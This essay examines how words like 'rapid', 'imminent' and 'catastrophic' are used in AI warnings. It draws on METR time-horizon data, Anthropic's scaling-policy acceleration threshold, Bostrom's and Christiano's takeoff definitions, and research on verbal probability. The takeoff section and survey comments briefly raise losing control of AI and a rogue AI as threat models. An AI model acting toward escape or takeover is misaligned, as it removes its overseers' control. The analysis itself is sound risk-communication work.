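A permanent dictatorship could take fifty years to establish, and a power cut that engineers repair by morning could begin tonight. How fast a harm comes is therefore a separate matter from how bad it is or how long it lasts. "Rapid" is the usual word for speed in warnings about AI, and people use it to make at least four different claims:

- Capability is growing fast. AI systems can do much more this year than they could last year.
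- The growth is speeding up. Systems are improving faster this year than they did last year.
- Harm would unfold fast once it began. A cyberattack might spread round the world in an hour.
- Change outruns the response. New systems arrive before testers, defenders or legislators have dealt with the old ones.

"Imminent" means that something will start soon. An asteroid impact due in 2090 would do its damage within minutes, but it isn't imminent. A slow leak in a dam can be imminent, since it may start tomorrow.

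The first two claims are the easiest to confuse, partly because whether growth is speeding up can depend on the unit. Suppose the longest task that AI systems can handle doubles every six months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. The gains are one hour, two hours and four hours, so growth measured in hours is speeding up. But the doubling time never changes, so growth measured in percentages is fast and steady. A speaker who says that AI progress is "accelerating" may mean only that the absolute gains are getting larger, as they do under any steady percentage growth. The stronger claim is that the doubling time is getting shorter.

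### "High velocity" in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, and explains that such a risk "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations". This combines the third claim with the fourth, which often go together, but either can be true alone. A computer worm that spreads in six hours is rapid, but it doesn't outpace defenders who can update every machine in one hour. A biased hiring system might take three years to do most of its damage and still outpace courts that need five years to decide a case.

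A harm outpaces the response when it spreads in less time than people need to stop it. Faster updates or quicker courts could let people stop it in time, even if the AI system stayed the same. The fourth claim is therefore partly about institutions, and a critic can reject it while accepting every figure about AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the fourth claim in mind when he argues for slowing AI progress "enough for safety to keep up". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the proposals in his essay of 30 November 2026. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars its use in research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also called a six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model "very substantial", because the leading American companies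 are rarely more than a few months apart, though six weeks is very little time for a legislature.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

The best-known figures for growth come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

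METR researchers, among them Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a revised set of tasks. A doubling time of *d* days multiplies the horizon over a year by

yearly factor = 2^(365/*d*)

The table applies this to METR's January figures.

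| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | Nearly 300 times |

A modest revision to the long-run figure makes little difference, since a doubling time of 207 days would still give a yearly factor of 3.4. The choice of period matters much more, even though all three rows of the table accurately summarize the same models. Starting from a horizon of one hour, two years at the slowest rate lead to tasks of about 13 hours, while two years at the fastest lead to tasks that would take a person more than seven working weeks.

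A long period includes more models, so one unusual release affects the trend less, but it also includes years when companies built AI differently. A short period reflects recent change more closely but uses fewer models. Someone who picks the starting year after seeing the results can make progress look either fast or moderate. News reports can also confuse estimates for different periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, although the original paper reported seven months. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for the period since 2023.

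The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. So the evidence can strongly support the claim that "AI is improving rapidly" even if it leaves "AI can do a day's work" uncertain.

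Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The original paper estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, at about 50 minutes, so the best models had passed the easier range by then. Some of the fast growth before that date may be due more to the choice of tasks than to improvements in the models.

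#### Where the measurement fails

METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time to locate that model's 50 per cent point. By January 2026 its set contained few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. If a model fails only three tasks, its horizon might be 20 hours or 60, and a flaw in one task could determine which estimate METR gets. As a result, nobody can tell from the chart whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

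METR replied by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America, progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

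The technology writer Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI released about work inside the company, he argues that the length of task its AI completes with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a machine has to mark them. His evidence is closer to what people want to know than benchmark results are, but employees may give better models harder and messier work, which would hold the success rate down even while ability rises. For now, the evidence supports "rapid" well for tasks with checkable answers, but much less well for the rest of a researcher's job.

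### Fast but steady

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. On this measure progress was rapid over those two years, but the two rates are so close that they give little sign that it was accelerating.

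The evidence for acceleration is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch also estimates that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Progress seems to have sped up in 2024 and then continued at a steady, faster rate, so whether it "is accelerating" depends on whether the speaker is looking back one year or four.

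METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer figures for one company, drawing on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of that earlier period came after the acceleration that Epoch found, so this would be a second acceleration.

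The two indices can disagree because they cover different models. Epoch's follows public models from every company, while METR also saw models that Anthropic had finished but not released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it, and that the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. If he is right, outsiders will learn of an acceleration months after it begins.

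METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make current growth look faster than it is. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

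### What counts as "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fixes a number for the second claim. One of its capability thresholds concerns AI that automates research, and the company can reach it in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there might be "dramatic acceleration", which under version 3.4 requires the following:

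- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate.
- The baseline is both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from automated research, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
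- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of baseline progress into one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power, which the policy calls the "effective scaleup". A second year at the same rate would multiply it by nine again:

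3 × 3 = 9 in one baseline year

9 × 9 = 81 in two baseline years, or one year at double the rate

Doubling the rate halves the doubling time, here from about 115 days to 58. A figure of 18 would only double the size of the yearly increase.

#### The ambiguity in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, reworded the threshold to require that a model be able to "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year", as Williams and Freund quote it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Readers told Anthropic that this was unclear. In its note on version 3.1, issued in April, Anthropic explained that the phrase could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and that it meant only the first. The company called the change a clarification that left the substance largely unchanged.

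In the same months, a company can pass the threshold on one reading and not on the other. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that colleagues disagreed. If he was right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold on the productivity reading, though doubling research output need not double progress.

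Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how far apart the two quantities are. Her reasoning can use Anthropic's own example. If computing power still only triples in a year, an 81-fold scaleup requires algorithms to improve 27-fold:

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³

So algorithms have to improve at three times their old rate. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling that rate with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

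Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort. Cotra's calculation also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. But on any plausible version of it, doubling productivity produces much less than double the progress. The clarification in version 3.1 therefore made the threshold much more demanding than it was under one of the two readings of version 3.0.

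The old wording also tied the baseline to 2018-2024. By version 3.4 Anthropic had replaced those dates with the fastest rate of progress sustained over an extended period without much help from AI. The new baseline is harder to double if progress was faster in the later years, as Epoch's figures suggest, but outsiders can't calculate it without the company's data.

### Two statements from September 2026

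On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This seems to contradict Amodei's claim.

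The statements are compatible because the system card sets three conditions that the essay doesn't: the speed-up has to be at least twofold, it has to last, and AI has to be the cause. Amodei gave no multiple and described a period of a few months. Mowshowitz reports that the same system card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The table shows what that would mean if the baseline were the ninefold year in Anthropic's example.

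| Pace of progress | Scaleup in three months | Scaleup in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| 1.5 times baseline | 2.3 times | 27 times |
| 2 times baseline | 3 times | 81 times |

At 1.5 times the baseline pace, a year's scaleup is three times as large as it would be at the baseline pace. Someone could fairly call that "drastically faster", but it would still be below Anthropic's threshold. The first column also shows why the word "sustained" matters. After three months the scaleups are 1.7, 2.3 and 3 times, and with only one or two new models to measure, a company could easily mistake one pace for another.

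The wording is still unfortunate, because Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling, and "drastically faster" sounds like the same thing. A reader who knew the policy might reasonably have thought Amodei meant that the company had crossed its threshold, while someone who had read only the system card would have been much less alarmed. Amodei could have prevented this confusion by giving the estimate of 1.5.

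Later evidence gave more support to the stronger statement. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model put the figure at about 1.7 times, and METR's figure in November was 1.9. METR said its estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 partly reflects better data and doesn't by itself mean that progress sped up further during those weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The cautious finding in September may therefore have been wrong at the time.

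METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

### "Imminent"

In early November 2026, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what followed. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model had met the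 threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts progress that Anthropic observes "or expects". But the "imminent" event turned out to be Anthropic's own decision, which it could have made a week earlier or a month later on much the same evidence. Because the prospectus used the word "may", its warning would have been equally correct if nothing had happened.

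Earlier versions of the policy used the word just as loosely. Williams and Freund quote a clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was on track to "imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. An even earlier version mentioned "imminent global catastrophe". Neither passage, as quoted, gives a number of days or months.

A growth rate can't supply the missing date on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of human work, and that the best horizon today is 16 hours. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings:

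3.3 × 89 days ≈ 10 months

3.3 × 196.5 days ≈ 21 months

If the estimate of today's horizon is also wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible, the range widens to 6–29 months. Someone who thinks the danger begins at a 16-hour horizon would say it has already arrived. People who agree that progress is rapid can therefore disagree about whether danger is imminent, because they have different estimates of today's horizon and different ideas of what level is dangerous.

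The EU Code takes a better approach by requiring companies that follow it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each date. The estimate may be badly wrong, but unlike "imminent", it commits the company to a timeframe.

"Imminent" can also mean that the time for acting is running out. If a river will flood in four months and a flood wall takes five months to build, the flood is not imminent in the ordinary sense, but it's already too late to finish the wall in time. Speakers who warn that an AI danger is imminent sometimes mean this. They should then say how long the response would take as well as how long remains before the danger.

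### Two definitions of a fast takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He was mainly interested in how much time people would have to respond. A fast takeoff would leave them almost none, while a slow one would leave enough time for new institutions, laws and research.

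*Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines the speed of takeoff by the growth of world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The word "complete" is necessary because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too.

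Even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve much faster economic growth than the world is used to. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year. A journalist who reported that Christiano expected AI to develop "slowly" would mislead readers.

The two definitions can classify the same future differently:

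| Imagined future | Bostrom | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles over four years, then AI goes from human level to far beyond it in three days and output doubles in one year | Fast | Slow |
| AI takes 20 years to go from human level to far beyond it, but governments forbid its use until the end, and then output doubles in one year | Slow | Fast |
| Output doubles over four years, then AI makes the same climb in eight months and output doubles in one year | Moderate | Slow |

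Applying Bostrom's definition requires agreement on when AI reaches human level and when it has gone far enough beyond it. Researchers dispute both points, and the first may be hard to recognise even in hindsight if AI is superhuman at mathematics but poor at judgement. Christiano's definition is easier to apply because statisticians already measure world output. But output depends on how people use AI as well as on what AI can do, and the definition can't be applied if a catastrophe occurs before output has doubled in either period. Bostrom's definition is more useful to someone who mainly fears losing control of AI within days, and Christiano's to someone who wants to know whether economic changes will provide several years' warning.

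Cotra's article is subtitled "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", a claim that depends on acceleration compounding. Many readers would call that a fast takeoff. Bostrom would probably classify it as moderate, since the change would take months. On Christiano's definition, the classification would depend on whether the world economy had already doubled over four years. At 3 per cent a year, it had grown by less than 13 per cent in the previous four.

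## How listeners understand words for risk

Most people who hear that AI could cause a "catastrophe" have never read a definition of the word in a statute, safety policy or survey, so they rely on what it usually means to them. Researchers have measured such meanings most thoroughly for verbal probabilities, such as "unlikely" or "a slight chance", which appear in almost every warning. Because these phrases stand in for numbers, researchers can measure how far the reader's number is from the writer's.

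### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

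Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence behind intelligence estimates was too rough to support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and kept five levels between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
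| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for a chance of 15 per cent, or for anything between 0 and 2 per cent. The second gap would be a serious problem in a debate about AI, because many forecasts of extinction fall there. An analyst using only these phrases could not distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, and might have to call both impossible.

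Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate at all, and never to put an adjective before "possibility". "Serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" suggest odds without committing the writer to any. "A real possibility of catastrophe" has the same problem, because it sounds more definite than "a possibility" but gives no odds.

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets", and one of them replied that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen phrase however hard the writer works on it. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Such lists have since become routine in American intelligence estimates, according to a book review on the CIA's website.

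#### Which words people agreed on

At about the same time Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. It asked them to choose a chance from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 per cent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. These are some of the analysts' results:

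| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60%, with a second peak | 49% |

Trained readers shared a meaning for "probably" but not for "serious possibility", even after Kent had complained about it for more than a decade. Policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts, as the State Department's staff had in 1951.

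Warnings about AI often use the word "could". A writer who says that AI "could" cause a catastrophe may mean only that the chance is above zero, while some readers take it to mean about one in two. The survey somewhat exaggerates this difference because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. An analyst who thought that "could" covered everything from 10 to 90 per cent was counted as answering 50.

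Wark's respondents agreed even less about words for size. Nearly half rejected giving "considerable" a number, and the most common answer among the rest was 10 to 100. For "many", the most common answer was 10 to 1,000. Almost everyone was willing to define "the next few years", but 19 per cent chose two to three years, 30 per cent two to four and 34 per cent two to five. If a speaker says that dangerous AI will arrive in the next few years, one listener may expect it two years earlier than another.

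### The climate panel's scale

The IPCC publishes a numerical range for each of its probability phrases. "Virtually certain" means a chance above 99 per cent, "likely" above 66 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases as the panel intends.

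The 223 volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and 60 per cent were students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's list of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the probability phrase in every sentence.

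The table shows how many people in the first two groups gave a range entirely within the official one, and how many gave a range entirely outside it. The rest gave ranges that partly overlapped the official one.

| Phrase and official meaning | Fits, without list | Fits, with list | Outside, without list | Outside, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3% | 6% | 32% | 27% |
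| Likely (above 66%) | 8% | 16% | 19% | 13% |
| More likely than not (above 50%) | 40% | 42% | 3% | 9% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 5% | 7% | 51% | 52% |

Having the definitions one click away barely helped. The test for a fit was strict, since reading "very likely" as 85 to 99 per cent would have counted as only a partial fit. Even so, about half of each group put every plausible value for "very unlikely" above 10 per cent. When people's best estimates fell outside the official range, they were too close to the middle of the scale, so people took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

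The wording of the sentences was partly to blame. Budescu and colleagues had reworded some sentences to balance the phrases, which produced double negatives such as a statement that it is "very unlikely" that hot extremes "will not continue" to become more frequent. In *Never Say "Not"*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording harms people's judgements. But the answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase, so awkward grammar can't fully explain the results.

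#### Putting the number beside the word

The team repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), summarising the results for the IPCC, reported that the public in every sample took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than intended. When the range appeared next to the phrase each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers came closer to the official meaning and could better tell the phrases apart. Their interpretations were also more similar across languages. A definition at the back of a document therefore helps readers much less than the same definition inside the sentence. If a company defines "severe harm" only once, in a framework, people who see the phrase in its press releases are likely to misunderstand it.

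Writers can also change the definitions to match what readers already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, measured how people use phrases for probability and built lists of definitions from the results. People understood these lists better than the ones used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. For example, if most people think "unlikely" means about 20 per cent, a list that gives it a range around 20 is easier for them to follow than one that defines it as 0 to 33 per cent.

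Numbers can be ambiguous too. People often treat multiples of five as rounded, so a reader may take "a 65 per cent chance" as approximate and "a 52 per cent chance" as exact, even when both are guesses. It can also be unclear what a probability measures. On a frequentist view, it is how often something would happen over many repetitions, while on a Bayesian view it is a degree of belief. The IPCC uses both kinds of statistics, so Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, concludes that a phrase such as "very likely" expresses only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to some method. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are simpler to interpret, because there are no repetitions to count and the number can only be somebody's degree of belief.

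#### When people translate correctly and still choose differently

Writers generally prefer to give probabilities in words, but readers prefer numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested whether the choice affects decisions. Two hundred people in Britain each drew five lottery tickets, each worth either £2 or nothing. Half learned the chance of winning as an IPCC phrase, such as "likely", and the others as a number, such as 75 per cent. They then named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket. A ticket with a 75 per cent chance of paying £2 is worth £1.50 on average.

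When the chance of winning was medium or high, people who saw only a phrase asked for less than people who saw a number. This held even for those who later translated the phrase into the exact number the other group had seen. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unclear. A reader who guesses that "likely" means 75 per cent still doesn't know whether the guess is right.

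This result may not apply directly to warnings, because the tickets offered a gain. Earlier research that Bodenberger and Thommes cite suggests that ambiguity aversion may be limited to gains at moderate or high probabilities. An AI catastrophe is a loss, usually with a low probability, and people facing vague odds of a loss may behave quite differently. But the experiment shows that teaching everyone the same definitions wouldn't make words and numbers interchangeable.

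### The severity effect

People tend to understand a word like "possible" as meaning a higher chance when the outcome is more severe. Psychologists call this the severity effect. For example, if a doctor tells one patient that insomnia is "possible" and another that deafness is "possible", the second patient will tend to understand a higher chance, even if the two conditions are equally common. This comparison comes from Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006). Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) trace the effect through that study and those of Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011) in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and language models express doubt.

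Listeners assign a higher number to a phrase like "a slight chance" when the event is severe, but this effect is easy to miss because severe events are often rare, and rarity lowers the number. People read "a slight chance" of something common as a higher number than "a slight chance" of something rare. Weber and Hilton found the effect of severity by accounting for how common each event was.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert explain the severity effect by tact. People soften bad news, and listeners know this, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" suspects that the doctor thinks it probable and is being kind. Speakers do hedge more when the consequences are serious, which is some evidence for the first half of this explanation. Another explanation is that underestimating a risk is often worse than overestimating it. Someone who underestimates the chance of a flood may lose the house,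 whereas overestimating it wastes only an afternoon moving furniture upstairs, so it makes sense to err on the high side. Harris and Corner found the severity effect for environmental risks too, which favours the second explanation, because people writing about flooding have less reason to be tactful than a doctor talking to a patient.

If listeners are correcting for tact, the effect should shrink when they know the speaker is blunt or that a machine produced the message. If they are guarding against a serious mistake, the effect should persist in both cases and perhaps be strongest when they can do something about the danger. Both explanations could be true, for different people or for the same person on different occasions.

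So in the phrase "a small chance of catastrophe", the word "catastrophe" affects how likely the listener thinks the event is, as well as how much damage they expect. It can raise or lower their estimate of the probability, depending on whether they are thinking more about how bad catastrophes are or how rare they are. The experiments were about illnesses and environmental hazards, so any estimate of how large the effect is for a word like "extinction" would be a guess.

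A speaker can also mislead people by changing only the word for severity. For example, a speaker might say "there is a small chance that this model will cause a catastrophe" instead of "there is a small chance that this model will cause serious harm". If every catastrophe counts as serious harm, a catastrophe can't be more likely than serious harm. Yet the severity effect could lead an audience to assign the catastrophe a higher probability. A speaker who chose the stronger noun for emphasis would then have made the harm seem both larger and more likely without any new evidence.

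Such errors matter more when probabilities are small. Wark's analysts most often put "some slight chance" at 10 per cent, but the questionnaire offered nothing between 0 and 10, so a reader who thought of 1 per cent and one who thought of 8 could have given the same answer. The difference matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster that would kill a million people, because the expected toll is 10,000 deaths at 1 per cent and 80,000 at 8 per cent. Writing "a 1 per cent chance" removes most of the problem, although a listener who distrusts the speaker may adjust a number upwards too.

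### "Danger", "warning" and "catastrophic" tornadoes

Words for severity are harder to express as a single number than "likely" is, so researchers have mostly asked people to rank them. Safety labels are the standard example. Under the American standard for product labels, "danger" marks a hazard that will kill or seriously injure someone who doesn't avoid it, "warning" marks one that could do so, and "caution" marks one that could cause a minor or moderate injury. "Danger" and "warning" therefore describe the same severity and differ only in probability.

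In experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, Michael Wogalter, Clayton Silver and other psychologists asked people to rate how much hazard words such as "danger", "warning" and "caution" suggested. People generally rated "danger" above the other two, and "deadly" higher still, but they often made little or no distinction between "warning" and "caution". Readers therefore often miss the most important boundary in the standard, between an injury that might kill and one that probably wouldn't. People who hear an AI risk called "catastrophic" will probably rank it above a "serious" one, but they may still disagree about how many more deaths it implies.

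American tornado warnings are a closer comparison, because they use the word "catastrophic". In 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, and the next year the National Weather Service began testing warnings that describe a storm's likely impact. An ordinary warning has no damage tag, but forecasters add the tag "considerable" for a more dangerous storm and "catastrophic" only in the rare cases when a violent tornado threatens a populated area.

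Mark Casteel (2016) asked volunteers to imagine managing a factory and deciding whether to send the staff to shelter. They were more inclined to do so after reading an impact-based warning than a conventional one. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States and found that more severe predicted consequences made them more likely to say they would protect themselves, though further increases in severity had less effect when the predictions were already severe. The most severe descriptions also led more people to say they would leave home, which can be more dangerous than sheltering in a basement or an inner room.

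Both studies measured what people said they would do in a tornado, not what they did in one. The warnings also combined the tag with sentences about flattened houses and flying debris, so the studies don't isolate the effect of the word "catastrophic". They do suggest that people treat a stronger impact warning as a different message and may act differently. In a tornado, the right action is well known, and the warning names the place and the next half-hour. Someone who hears a warning of catastrophic AI risk has to work out what to do, where and when, so we can't infer from the tornado results what that person will conclude.

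### What AI experts had in mind

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. The survey defined "artificial general intelligence" as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field also asked about "catastrophic risks", but the paper does not define the term.

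Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These figures total 120 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger that engineers should still work on. Some respondents may also have pictured different catastrophes in the two questions, such as a cyberattack on hospitals in the first and a robot uprising in the second.

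Their written comments make this plausible. Field asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI, and printed a selection of the answers. One respondent rejected the idea that AI will eventually destroy humans. Another thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. A third complained that people imagine a rogue AI when they should worry about slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more likely. The third comment is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and the first is about her decisive one. The first and third respondents could both have ticked "agree" on the question about concern while having almost no views in common.

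Field chose which comments to print, so the comments don't show how common each picture was. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people who received the survey replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Still, the professions differed widely. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Without a definition of "catastrophic", we can't tell how much of that gap comes from different views about AI and how much from different understandings of the word.

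Field's paper also shows how a term can change when one researcher summarises another. It reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" above 10 per cent. The survey's phrase was "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. Someone who knows "catastrophic" from California's law would take the summary to mean something millions of times smaller than extinction.

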